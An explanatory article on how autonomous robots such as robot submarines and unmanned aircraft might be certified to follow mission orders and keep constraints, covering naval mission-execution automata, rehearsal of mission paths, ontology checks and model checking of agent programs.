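# Can autonomous robots be certified to follow orders and constraints?

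## What a certificate for an autonomous robot would have to show

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions for some time without a person controlling it. Certifying one means vouching, before it leaves, for how it will behave when nobody can intervene. Robot submarines are a clear example, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and a submarine can be out of contact for hours or days. Suppose an operator, the person who orders, supervises and answers for the mission, sends one to search an area of sea and take a water sample there while staying at least 1,000 metres from other vessels. The search and the sample are goals. Together with instructions on what to do after each outcome, they make up the robot's mission orders. The 1,000-metre distance is a constraint, a condition the robot must meet while carrying out those orders. Once it dives, the operator cannot clear up a misunderstanding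 or recall the submarine.

### Four claims

A certificate worth relying on would have to support four claims: that the orders express what the operator means, that the robot can carry them out, that it can detect an approaching breach of a constraint early enough to act, and that the operator trusts the robot as much as the evidence for the first three claims justifies. These claims are easy to confuse, and good evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

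The order to the submarine does not fully express what its operator means. A recovery ship is a vessel, so a robot that applied the 1,000-metre limit literally could never come back aboard. The order also leaves open whether distance is measured along the surface or through the water, and what the robot should do if a fishing boat anchors in the middle of the search area. A human crew would fill these gaps with common sense or ask, but the robot has only the orders as given.

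To carry out its orders, the robot needs propulsion, a working sampler and enough battery to return. It must also be able to fix its position without satellite signals, accurately enough to establish that it has covered the whole area. It must register correctly whether each goal has succeeded or failed, because its next step depends on the result. If the sampler closes empty but reports success, the robot will continue the mission as if it had collected a sample. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) sets a similar requirement for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For an autonomous robot, the argument must specify how the system handles failures without human help and cover changes in surroundings, such as the move from inshore to offshore waters.

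Detecting a breach in time depends on physics as much as on software. Suppose the submarine travels at 2 metres per second and a ship holds a course straight towards it at 10. Because the submarine has only one fifth of the ship's speed, the ship will pass within one fifth of the distance at which it was first detected, whatever heading the submarine takes. Detection at 5,000 metres is therefore just enough to preserve the 1,000-metre margin. If noisy water cuts detection to 3,000 metres, the ship will pass within 600 metres, and no decision by the submarine's program can prevent the breach. A certificate for this constraint would be of little use unless it also stated a minimum detection range and a maximum speed for the surrounding traffic.

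The claim about trust concerns the operator, because trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the robot merits that reliance in the conditions at hand, whatever anyone believes about it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability in those conditions, and it can be too high or too low. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) quotes a warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, that both over-trust and under-trust lead people to misapply autonomous systems. Costello, a US naval officer, also describes a fatal collision in Florida in May 2016 in which neither a Tesla running in its Autopilot mode nor its driver braked. The federal report found no fault with the vehicle, because Autopilot required a driver ready to take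 over at any moment. Costello interprets the crash as a human putting too much trust in a machine.

A certificate can produce trust, which is part of its purpose. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* lists certification, along with simulation and testing, among the things people need before they can direct maritime robots from a distance with authority and trust. But an operator who forgets the certificate's conditions will trust the robot just as much in waters where nobody has tested it.

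### Verification, validation, certification and qualification

Engineers check a system in two ways. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification, and validation checks that the specification and the system serve what people need. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA phrases verification as "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" The distinction applies to the requirements as well as to the finished product, as Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) explain in a symposium presentation. Their four questions, applied to the submarine, are roughly as follows.

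| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| The orders | Are they complete and free of contradiction, with a next step for every outcome? | Do they ask for what the operator needs, including a way back aboard? |
| The robot | Is there objective evidence that it meets the orders? | Does it do the job at sea, with an ordinary crew operating it? |

A submarine ordered to stay 1,000 metres from its own recovery ship would pass product verification if it obeyed. The fault would be in the orders, so testing the submarine against them could not reveal it.

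ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, distinguishes verification from validation differently. Verification confirms that a claim is true, typically a claim about results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Robot engineers use the terms this way less often, but the distinction is a useful reminder that a certificate issued before a mission is a forecast, however solid the record behind it.

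ISO/IEC define certification as a third party's statement that an object, such as a product or a person, fulfils specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in the object as a user. The statement has a defined scope and does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. Military practice does not fit this definition neatly, because a navy that clears its own aircraft for flight is also their user. In a broader sense that covers both cases, certification is an authority's formal statement that a system meets set requirements under stated conditions.

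ISO/IEC provide for surveillance, the systematic repetition of checks to keep a certification statement valid. NASA certifies a design once, however many units it builds, but the supporting verification holds only as long as the design does not change. That condition is hard to meet if developers revise a robot's software between missions.

Qualification has two meanings. At NASA, it means testing a design at the extremes of its expected environment. In naval aviation, it means that a commander has approved a particular pilot for particular duties based on demonstrated performance. The naval sense is the relevant one for robots because it offers a model for approving an individual machine for a particular job.

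### Between the aircraft and the pilot

The US Navy certifies aircraft and qualifies pilots by separate procedures, and each depends on the other. Costello describes aircraft certification as an engineering process in which specialists at the Naval Air Systems Command each review the evidence in their own field, such as flight controls or software. That evidence ranges from expert opinion to detailed engineering analysis. If the specialists accept the risk, the command issues a flight clearance. The clearance covers the aircraft when it is flown by a qualified pilot, who remains responsible for it.

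Pilots qualify largely by earning trust. A pilot must log a minimum number of flight hours and show competence in procedures, but the commanding officer grants full qualification only when satisfied that the pilot will make good decisions when conditions depart from the plan. Jet pilots normally qualify fully within two and a half years in their fleet squadron. Helicopter pilots also face a board of squadron leaders who test their judgement under pressure.

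Together the two procedures can accommodate a good deal of automation. American carriers have a system that lands a jet on deck with no input from the pilot, and the Navy recertifies it every 24 months. The main criterion is that test engineers have 95 per cent confidence that the arresting hook's mean touchdown point lies within 15 feet of the target. The Navy still relies on the pilot's experience to cover what this criterion leaves out. The pilot guards the controls throughout, and the Navy bars pilots from using the system until they have completed a six-month deployment, except in extreme circumstances, because a novice may not recognise an approach that is going wrong.

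The engineers of the X-47, an unmanned jet that landed on a carrier in July 2013, left as little as possible to the aircraft's judgement. They hard-coded its responses to hardware and software failures and kept a person able to override it. If the control link failed, the X-47 would either fly a preplanned approach to one of three airports or ditch in the ocean. With these measures, it obtained limited certification for its demonstration flights.

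The submarine fits neither arrangement. It has no pilot aboard and no link through which a person could override it, and its mission may require more decisions than its designers can script. Certifying it only as a machine would leave out the judgement that a pilot supplies. Commanders infer that a person who has coped with many surprises will probably cope with the next, and qualifying the submarine only as a pilot would rely on the same inference. Nobody has established that this inference holds for software, which may handle a thousand situations well and fail in one that a person would find easy. Costello concluded in 2020 that no method existed for certifying a vehicle to make decisions then reserved for qualified pilots.

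More recent evidence suggests that practice has moved slowly. In a survey of developers, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24 per cent of 41 respondents reported that their system had gone through certification. They listed NASA standards, an internal standard and the Security Technical Implementation Guide, which covers secure configuration rather than whether a robot follows orders. The sample is small, but *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* also reports that a lack of established standards and benchmarks complicates regulatory approval.

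New certification schemes are still proposals. *ARC* (2026) would have an independent body certify the whole robot, much as aircraft are certified, after separate tests of the AI model inside it. It describes this framework as a draft open to revision. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), also a draft, extends the scheme to healthcare. It would drop the overall score and compare what a robot has demonstrated with what a particular task requires, so that strength in one respect cannot make up for weakness in another. This would be closer to how a commander approves a pilot for a duty.

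### Following orders and keeping constraints

A certificate has to show both that a robot follows orders and that it keeps constraints, because it can do either without the other. A robot that never leaves the dock breaks no constraint but completes no search, and one that completes every search may still pass within 200 metres of ships it was required to avoid. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a research project at the US Navy's graduate university, includes both properties in its aim that remote systems "will do what they are told to do" and "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

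Computer scientists call these two kinds of property safety and liveness. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens. (In this technical sense, a breach of safety need not be dangerous.) To prove that the submarine always keeps its distance, one shows that the condition holds at launch and that no step the submarine can take will break it. This doesn't prove that the submarine will ever take the sample. Proving that requires a quantity that shrinks as the mission proceeds and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of unsearched squares on the chart.

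The same asymmetry applies to evidence from a mission. One log entry at 900 metres disproves the claim that the submarine always keeps 1,000 metres away, but no log, however long, can disprove the claim that it will eventually take the sample. Operators can avoid this problem by setting a deadline, because the robot can detect a missed deadline and respond to it.

The order and the constraint can also conflict. If a fishing fleet settles over the search area, there may be no route that satisfies both, and the robot needs an instruction for that case as well. An authority would need to count both breaches and completed searches, because counting only breaches would favour robots that abandon their missions early, while counting only completed searches would favour robots that breach the constraint to finish.

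There are five main views on how to establish this, or whether anyone can. The Naval Postgraduate School project would have the operator write mission orders in a form that people and software can check before launch. Specialists in formal verification would prove, mathematically or by exhaustive computer checking, that the robot's decision-making program has the properties the mission requires. Other engineers would certify a run-time monitor, a simple component that watches the robot in operation and takes over before it breaks a constraint. Others propose licensing robots in stages, as people are licensed, and giving them wider duties after they have demonstrated their performance. Sceptics deny that any of these methods can yield an adequate certificate.

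## Orders that an operator can check on every path

Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, argue that the arrangement navies have long used for crews out of contact can also work for robots. A captain with clear written orders and a qualified crew can spend weeks without speaking to headquarters, and the commander who issued the orders is still responsible for the outcome. In their view, a robot doesn't need moral judgement as long as it can carry out each item in its orders and a person can read and test those orders in full before launch.

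They set three conditions. The operator must understand the mission well enough to know the order of its goals in every foreseeable case. The robot must execute the exact orders the operator approved, without any translation that might change their meaning. The orders may use only behaviours for which that robot has already earned trust, including recognising when it cannot finish a task or is about to breach a constraint.

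This approach is appealing largely because it requires little new technology. The first two conditions concern the orders, so officers can check them ashore with the skills they already use to check orders to ships and aircraft. The check also works for robots with very different software, as long as each can report how a goal ended.

### The search-and-sample mission

In the group's standard example, a robot submarine searches Area A and takes an environmental sample there, searches Area B, meets a second vehicle in Area C and goes to its recovery position. A plain list of these tasks only covers the case where each one succeeds. Unlike a human crew, the robot cannot ask for guidance or use its judgement when a task fails, so its orders must give a next step for failure as well as for success.

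The group later added a third outcome, "constraint", for when the robot breaks off a goal because it is about to breach a constraint. Treating this as an ordinary failure would also stop the robot in time, but a separate branch lets the operator order a different response. For example, the operator can send the robot on to Area B if it searches Area A without success, but straight to the rendezvous if it breaks off the search to avoid a breach.

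| Goal | After success | After failure | After "constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 5* |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4* |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to recovery position | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The group's published test runs show where the constraint branches of Goals 1, 4 and 5 lead. The two entries with an asterisk are assumptions based on treating an imminent breach like a failure.

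Six constraints apply:

1. Navigation stays accurate within acceptable limits (whole mission).
2. All safety equipment works (whole mission).
3. All mission systems work (Goals 1 to 3).
4. The robot stays 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep (Goals 1 to 4).
5. The robot can detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres (whole mission).
6. The robot stays at least 1,000 metres from surface vessels it has detected (particular goals).

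Constraint 6 depends on constraint 5 because, at the speeds assumed earlier, detection at 5,000 metres is just enough to keep the 1,000-metre distance. Constraint 6 does not cover the whole mission, so the operator can leave it off the recovery goal to let the robot come back aboard.

The wording still leaves gaps. Constraint 6 covers only vessels the robot has detected, so a robot that fails to detect a ship and passes within 200 metres of it has not broken the constraint. Constraint 1 gives no figure for "acceptable limits", although the group insists that every constraint must be clearly true or false. Nobody can test constraint 1 until someone supplies that figure.

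### Captain, watch officers and crew

The group's control software, the Rational Behavior Model, copies the chain of command on a crewed submarine. The strategic level, like the commanding officer, chooses the next goal. The tactical level, like the watch officers, works out how to achieve that goal, for example by planning a search pattern, and reports one of the three outcomes. The execution level, like the junior crew, moves the rudders, runs the thrusters and reads the sensors. After issuing a command, the strategic level does nothing until the tactical level reports an outcome.

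The operator writes orders for the strategic level in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which has a fixed set of goal types with agreed meanings, such as search, rendezvous and patrol. In a search order, the operator specifies what to achieve, and the tactical level determines the route. One example order covers a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres and a range of depths, with a required detection probability of 0.8.

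This division keeps the difficult software out of the part that the operator has to check. If Area A contains uncharted obstacles, the tactical level can explore it cell by cell, backing out of dead ends and marking them closed. Nobody can test that procedure on every possible seabed, and a fault might leave the robot searching forever. The group therefore adds a time limit, after which the search counts as a failure, and the orders already include a branch for failure. For the same reason, the group would accept experimental AI methods at the tactical level, as long as the strategic level still accounts for every outcome.

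The three levels must use the same meaning for each outcome, but the group's documents differ on these meanings. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) also uses "constraint" for a timeout, or for a case in which the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded. In the search-and-sample mission, when a search of Area A runs out of time, the robot goes to Area B if it reports a failure but to the rendezvous if it reports a constraint.

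### The Mission Execution Automaton

The group calls its mathematical model of the strategic level a Mission Execution Automaton. At its core is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. The definition has eight parts:

M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q0, F)

- Q is the set of states. The search-and-sample mission has seven: its five goals, "complete" and "abort".
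- q0 is the initial state, here Goal 1.
- F is the set of final states, here "complete" and "abort".
- Γi is the set of commands that the automaton can send to the tactical level.
- b is a blank command. It starts no behaviour, so no answer comes back and the automaton halts.
- γ assigns a command to each state, such as "search Area A" to Goal 1.
- Γr is the set of possible answers: success, failure and constraint.
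- δ gives the next state for each combination of a non-final state and an answer.

The group adds a set C of constraints and a function τ that lists the ones in force in each state.

The operator approves the function δ. With five goals and three answers, it has the 15 entries shown in the table above, and a missing entry is easy to spot. δ does not depend on how the robot reached its current goal, so after the rendezvous the robot heads for its recovery position whether or not it has a sample aboard. An operator who wants the two cases to differ has to write separate goals for them. This makes the orders longer, but it lets the operator see every distinction before approving them.

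The automaton generalises the Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) replaces the tape with any outside agent, robot or human, that can take commands and answer a fixed set of questions.

The limits that the group places on the automaton matter more for certification than this generality. The strategic level of a testable mission must have no loops, no unreachable goals and no dead ends other than the final states. Without loops, the robot attempts each goal at most once, so the search-and-sample mission ends after at most five goals, as long as each goal ends. The time limits are meant to ensure that each one does.

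The group's program for running such a mission is 14 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and the orders for the example take 28. The same 14 lines can run any other mission in this form, so a reviewer needs to study them only once.

### Rehearsing a mission at a keyboard

Before launch, a person can play the part of the robot. The program displays its first command, "search Area A", and the person types whether the goal succeeded, failed or ended with a constraint. The program then displays the next command, and so on until the mission ends. The person repeats the process with different answers until they have tried every possible sequence. The strategic level processes typed answers the same way as answers from a robot, so the rehearsal tests this level as well as the mission itself would.

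Brutzman and colleagues rehearsed an early version of the search-and-sample mission with only three yes-or-no questions: whether the search of Area A had succeeded, whether the robot had its sample and whether it was back at base. The answers can form six sequences rather than eight, because a robot that fails to search Area A never attempts the sample.

The program did what its authors intended on all six, but the results made them doubt the orders. They asked why the robot should go home after failing to get a sample in Area A when it could try Area B, and why it should carry on after getting a sample if the purpose was to collect one. They concluded that only a higher authority could say whether the orders contained a mistake. This is good evidence for rehearsing orders, because these were only ten sentences long and their authors had already reviewed them, yet the doubts arose only when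 they ran them. The problem was one of validation, so comparing the program with its specification could not have revealed it.

The same paper also shows how rehearsal can go wrong. It adds a check before each goal on whether the robot could carry out that goal ethically. This made eight yes-or-no questions with 256 conceivable combinations of answers, but the paper identifies only 19 sequences that could occur. Its authors examined all 19 and agreed that the program applied the constraints correctly.

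The printed material does not support them. The written constraint and the printed program both send the robot to the rendezvous if it cannot search Area A ethically, but in the printed test run it goes on to Area B. The printed program has 18 paths, and would have 19 only if that branch led to Area B. The program also aborts when sampling would be unethical, a case for which the written constraints give no instruction. The printed test may come from a different version, and the group's later test runs do go to the rendezvous. Even so, three experts reviewed 19 short sequences and the mismatch still appeared in print. Trying every path is of little use unless someone carefully compares each result with the order, and software does that more reliably when a person has written down the expected result in advance.

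A rehearsal also treats answers as separate when they may have a common cause. In one published run of the three-outcome mission, the search of Area A, the rendezvous and the return to base each end with a constraint, in that order, and the mission aborts. A single broken part could cause all three. Constraint 2 requires all safety equipment to work throughout the mission, so if one item fails for good during the search, the robot is already in breach when it starts the rendezvous and when it starts the return. Read literally, the orders forbid a damaged robot to return, and they do not specify what it should physically do when it aborts. An alert officer could catch this in rehearsal, but only by asking what had caused each answer.

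### Counting the paths

The paths are easiest to count backwards from the end of the mission. Each goal has two outcomes, so there are 2 ways to finish from Goal 5. Both outcomes of Goal 4 lead to Goal 5, giving 4 ways, and both outcomes of Goal 3 lead to Goal 4, giving 8. From Goal 2, success leads to Goal 3 and failure to Goal 5, giving 8 + 2 = 10. The two outcomes of Goal 1 lead to Goals 2 and 3, so the success-or-failure version has 10 + 8 = 18 paths in total.

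With three outcomes and the branches in the table, there are 3 paths from Goal 5, 9 from Goal 4, 27 from Goal 3 and 27 + 3 + 3 = 33 from Goal 2. From Goal 1 there are 33 + 27 + 9 = 69. If the two assumed branches led to other later goals, this total would be between 57 and 93. At a minute per path, an officer could rehearse all 69 in a little over an hour.

Checking every path quickly becomes impractical as missions get longer. If 20 goals form a chain, and each has three outcomes that all lead to the next goal, there are 60 transitions to check but 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion. Rehearsing them all at one per second would take about 110 years. The group accepts that a person can exhaustively test only missions with few goals.

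Checking the 60 transitions instead would establish that the robot always takes the next step its orders give, but not where a series of reasonable steps leads. In the search-and-sample mission, when the search of Area A fails, the robot can reasonably move on to Area B, then to the rendezvous, then to recovery. But the orders call for sampling only in Area A, so this robot returns without having tried to take a sample, and the program reports "mission complete". Of the 69 paths, 23 end in "mission complete", and on 14 of those the robot has no sample, so an operator who reads the message as success would be wrong.

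The group builds long missions from shorter ones. Once people have checked a small mission thoroughly, it can serve as a single trusted behaviour within a larger one. For example, a chain of twenty goals could be split into four groups of five. Each group has 243 paths and the sequence of four groups has 81, so 1,053 rehearsals would cover what would otherwise take 3.5 billion. The drawback is that each group passes only success, failure or constraint to the level above, so the orders can't take into account why a group failed, even if the reason matters later in the mission.

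### What the ontology can check

Software can find some faults in the orders before anyone rehearses them. The command language is a form of XML, a common text format for structured data. Standard tools can therefore reject an order with a missing field or a word where a number should be, but they cannot check whether the orders make sense.

The group built a Mission Execution Ontology for this purpose. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and relations, with rules from which a program called a reasoner can draw conclusions. This one covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. For example, its rules require that a mission start with exactly one goal and that every constraint on a mission apply to all the goals in it.

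Rules M6 and M7 matter most for a certificate. They allow a vehicle to perform a mission only if it can recognise every constraint on the mission (M6) and is capable of achieving every goal (M7).

M6 tests whether a robot can recognise a breach, not whether it avoids one. A submarine with a 3,000-metre sonar passes if it can tell that the sonar's range is less than the 5,000 metres in constraint 5, and fails if it cannot measure that range.

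In the slides *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, Brutzman (2020) writes "Cannot be expressed in DL" beside both M6 and M7. This contradicts the group's claim that the mission rules make it impossible to define a valid mission that the intended vehicle cannot execute. DL is description logic, the family of logics behind the ontology, which limits what a rule can express so that a reasoner can always reach an answer. M6 has to compare all of a mission's constraints with those that a particular vehicle can recognise, and description logic cannot express that comparison.

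Even if the rules fitted, the ontology would have a second problem. It makes an open-world assumption, which means that it treats missing information as unknown rather than false. If nobody has recorded whether the submarine can recognise a breach of constraint 5, the reasoner finds no contradiction. Even a mission with no recorded goals is valid, because it might have goals that nobody listed. This assumption suits the web, which these tools were developed for, but a safety check should treat a missing record as a reason to stop.

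A database query can close both gaps. It would list every mission constraint that the vehicle is not recorded as able to recognise, and any result would block the launch. The project has the tools for this, but the three mission queries that the Naval Postgraduate School publishes only list the goals and their branches, find the first goal, and find goals that can follow themselves. The School leaves to future work the queries that would confirm that necessary constraints are present. In December 2020, Jon Cefalu demonstrated to the group a Python program that tests mission variations exhaustively and detects loops. It helps check the paths but not the vehicle's abilities.

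Default rules can also hide an omission. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) specifies that, in the project's later missions, a goal with no failure branch follows its success branch when it fails. If a planner forgot the failure branch for sampling, a robot that failed to collect a sample would continue as if it had one. An authority could avoid this by requiring planners to write out every branch.

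### Four harder missions

The project went on to design four missions that make increasing demands on the robot and its operator.

| Mission | Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Close to the ship, where a person can take over the controls | Tracking a person without getting in the way of the rescue |
| Lifeboat | Over the horizon, with intermittent contact | Preset instructions for lost contact, time limits and low fuel |
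| Pirates seizing a merchant ship | Far from the operator's ship, for a long time | Warnings, and lethal force with human authorisation |
| Hospital ship decoy | In port, against an opponent who uses deception | Identification of the target and human confirmation before an attack |

The sailor-overboard mission improves on the search-and-sample orders by defining how a mission ends. When the mission ends, the robot halts. It then prepares for recovery if it succeeded, deploys a beacon if it failed, or awaits orders if it met an unexpected problem. The lifeboat mission has to work without a person at the controls. For example, if fuel runs low, the robot may stay with the boat and act as a beacon while its power lasts.

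The pirate mission repeats goals, but exhaustive rehearsal requires missions without loops. The robot follows the merchant ship, reports, watches the pirates and repeats this until something changes. It may also repeat its warnings or its attack. Brutzman lists "Looping is necessary" among the mission's lessons. The diagrams describe the repetition as "algorithm restart, not unbounded looping", because human controllers can choose the next task by sending orders or setting them in advance. But a restart still returns the robot to an earlier goal, and each return multiplies the paths. If the robot goes five times round a loop of four goals, with every outcome leading to the next goal, there are as many paths as in the 20-goal chain.

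Time limits and low fuel will eventually end the repetition, but an officer still cannot rehearse every path. Brutzman and colleagues proposed in 2012 to move loops down to the tactical level and limit them by a count or a clock, so that the strategic level would contain only one goal. That works well for searching an area. In the pirate mission, it would move decisions about warning and attacking people out of the strategic level, which the officer rehearses and where the group most wants those decisions to be visible.

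In the hospital ship mission, an opponent plants devices on a friendly hospital ship that imitate the signals of an attacker. In one version, the robot swarm reacts directly to the signals and attacks the ship. In the other, the swarm must first identify the source and ask a person to confirm the attack. The person refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead. The comparison shows why the order of steps matters, but the designers wrote both outcomes into the diagrams, so it provides no evidence of how often a real robot would identify the ship correctly or how often a hurried person would refuse.

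### Phoenix, Aries and the programme since

Two robot submarines have used parts of this approach at sea. The School began building the first, Phoenix, in 1990 and ran missions in a test tank before taking it into Monterey Bay. By the group's account, all its missions in the water succeeded and it was never lost. Its program worked out actions from rules and facts, and had no branches for failed goals. The group later rejected this way of choosing actions because nobody can rehearse everything such reasoning might produce.

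Aries, a larger successor for ocean surveys, received its orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language and could branch on success or failure. The group tested such missions in the AUV Workbench simulator and then in Monterey Bay. These trials are good evidence that the three control levels and two-way branching can work in a real submarine. They did not test the constraint branch or the ontology, both of which came later.

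The evidence for the later work comes from diagrams, software tests and simulation. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) concluded in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that people can now keep control of unmanned systems over long distances and periods through well-defined orders and secure data. Raytheon Missiles & Defense funded the report and employed one of its authors. In December 2021 the project's researchers said they were ready to scale up to field experiments. The project's Naval Postgraduate School site was still online in July 2026, but its latest dated event was a symposium in March 2022, and it listed no sea trial of the constraint branch. A separate project page, online in June 2026, offered simulation playback as the demonstration.

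### Vessels that the robot does not detect

The main objection to the approach is that the robot's answers at sea may be wrong. In rehearsal, a person types "constraint" and the program responds correctly, but at sea the robot itself has to detect the approaching breach. If its detector misses 2 per cent of vessels, the probability that it misses at least one in 50 independent encounters is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Each time it misses a vessel, the strategic level receives no "constraint" answer and correctly continues with the current goal, so rehearsing all 69 paths does not reduce this probability.

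Real encounters are rarely independent, since noisy water may hide several ships in a row. With the same average miss rate of 2 per cent, this clustering would make both missions with no misses and missions with several misses more likely. The expected number of misses in 50 encounters would still be one.

The group replies that a robot must first qualify for each behaviour its orders use, including recognising constraints, just as a sailor qualifies before standing watch. An operator who lacks grounds to trust the detector should not send the robot. This is fair, because rehearsal was only meant to test the orders, and human lookouts miss ships too. But much of the assurance then depends on the qualification. To keep the chance of any miss in 50 independent encounters below 5 per cent, the detector could miss no more than about one vessel in 1,000. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence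 would take roughly 2,900 independent test encounters without a miss, in conditions like those of the mission. The ontology's relation between vehicle and constraint records only that the vehicle can recognise a breach, and has no place for such a figure.

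## Proving properties of the robot's decision program

A person can rehearse every path through a mission only if the mission is short and has no loops. Software can check far more cases, and it can check both the orders and the program that makes the robot's decisions. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues that engineers can formally verify those decisions if a single, separate component makes them.

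Many robots already have a suitable structure, similar to the naval group's three levels. The bottom level is hardware such as sensors and motors. Above it, control software such as an autopilot handles quantities that vary continuously, like speed and heading. The top component makes high-level choices, such as whether to divert. No checker can try every possible speed and heading, but the top component seldom needs exact values. It receives alerts that are true or false, such as that a vessel has come within 1,000 metres, and a checker can try every combination of those.

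Fisher, Dennis and Webster, who worked together at the University of Liverpool, want the robot's decision program to be a rational agent, meaning a program with explicit reasons for its choices. A neural network can also choose actions, but it is usually hard to tell why it chose them.

### An agent with three plans

The group writes its agents in a programming language called Gwendolen. An agent has beliefs, which are database entries about itself and its surroundings, and goals, which are tasks it has yet to achieve. Its plans specify what to do when something happens and the agent has certain beliefs or goals. These words are metaphors. An agent "believes" that a vessel is near if its database contains that entry, whether or not a vessel is near.

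Suppose the submarine's agent has the goal of searching an area, two possible beliefs and three plans. It always uses the first plan that applies:

1. If the battery is low, hold course for the recovery position.
2. If a vessel is within 1,000 metres, turn away.
3. Otherwise, continue the search on the present course.

The operator wants proof that the agent never chooses to continue on course when it believes a vessel is within 1,000 metres. Model checking can settle this by searching every state the agent can reach.

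The search needs a model made up of the agent's possible states and the steps between them. Here, each state combines the two beliefs with the action the agent chooses. The sonar and the battery gauge can give any reading at any time, except that a low battery stays low.

It also needs the property in a form with only one meaning. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as □ for "always, from now on" and ◊ for "now or at some later time". The group adds B for what the agent believes, G for its goals, I for what it intends and A for what it does. With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the property is:

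□(B vessel_near → ¬A continue_on_course)

The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and tests the property in each state it reaches.

| Believes a vessel is within 1,000 m | Believes the battery is low | Action | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Continue | Holds |
| Yes | No | Turn away | Holds |
| No | Yes | Continue | Holds |
| Yes | Yes | Continue | Fails |

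When the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure. Here, the submarine starts its search, the battery runs low, the submarine heads for the recovery position, and it holds that course when a vessel comes within 1,000 metres. If the programmer puts plan 2 ahead of plan 1 and runs the check again, all four states pass.

The original plans always sent a submarine with a low battery towards its recovery position. With the new order introduced by the repair, it may never get there, because the model allows vessels to stay near it forever. A checker would therefore fail to prove that the submarine eventually gets home, and would report an endless loop of turning away. The proof would succeed if the programmer added the assumption that the traffic eventually clears, but someone would have to establish that this assumption holds in the waters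 where the submarine will operate.

The group's checker, Agent JPF, extends a NASA tool for Java programs. It runs the agent program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent that might differ from the code. When an input could have more than one value, the checker tries each one. Program checkers like this one can take hours or days, while ordinary model checkers often finish in seconds.

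### Twenty-three properties of an unmanned aircraft

In *Certification of a Civil UAS*, Cameron, Webster and colleagues point out that a component that replaces an aircraft's pilot needs a new kind of evidence. They built a flight-simulation laboratory to develop that evidence.

The group's fullest attempt is Webster, Cameron and colleagues' *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014). Their agent, the Executive, flies a simulated unmanned aircraft from one airport to another while repeatedly polling seven subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and a sensor that detects other aircraft. The team wrote 23 properties for it, eight from the UK's Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews about airmanship, which covers what a competent pilot does without a written rule.

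| Requirement | Property checked |
|---|---|
| Turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in its emergency-avoidance phase |
| Do not taxi without permission | The agent never believes it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance |
| Watch for other aircraft | While cruising or avoiding an intruder, the agent keeps polling the detection sensor |
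| Check fuel before the approach | The agent never orders the approach to begin without a belief about the fuel level |
| Avoid closed airspace | After a closure notice, the agent eventually requests, receives and enacts a diversion |

The properties are weaker than the requirements. The property for head-on encounters does not include turning right. The team assumes that the route planner will choose a right turn and that the flight controls will carry it out. The same formula stands for two other rules, including the commander's duty to take "all possible measures" against a collision. The word "eventually" in the formula sets no deadline, so an agent that started to avoid an intruder after a minute would satisfy it. The team notes that other checkers can handle time limits.

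Most of the properties held at the first attempt. One property that failed was that the agent would eventually delete each fuel reading. The agent received a reading at three points in the flight but deleted it at only two, so an old reading could remain beside a new one. The agent might then have approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Simulated flights had not revealed the error, because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. The checker found it in under six minutes, after 28 states. The team added one instruction and ran the check again, and the property held in all 365 states. That run took just under two hours, or about 20 seconds per state.

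These checks covered the messages the agent receives. Checking a rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft also requires positions and speeds. The team therefore built a physical model of one encounter, in which an intruder approaches head-on at constant altitude, and reduced the Executive to the plans needed for avoidance. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft never came within 500 feet of the intruder at any of these ranges.

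With the sensor at 20,000 feet, the model predicted that the aircraft would pass 1,129 feet apart. The flight simulator gave 820 feet. Much of the 309-foot difference arose because aircraft in the model turned instantly. When the team gave the model the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, its prediction fell to 929 feet, 109 feet above the simulator's figure. The rule still held at every sensor range.

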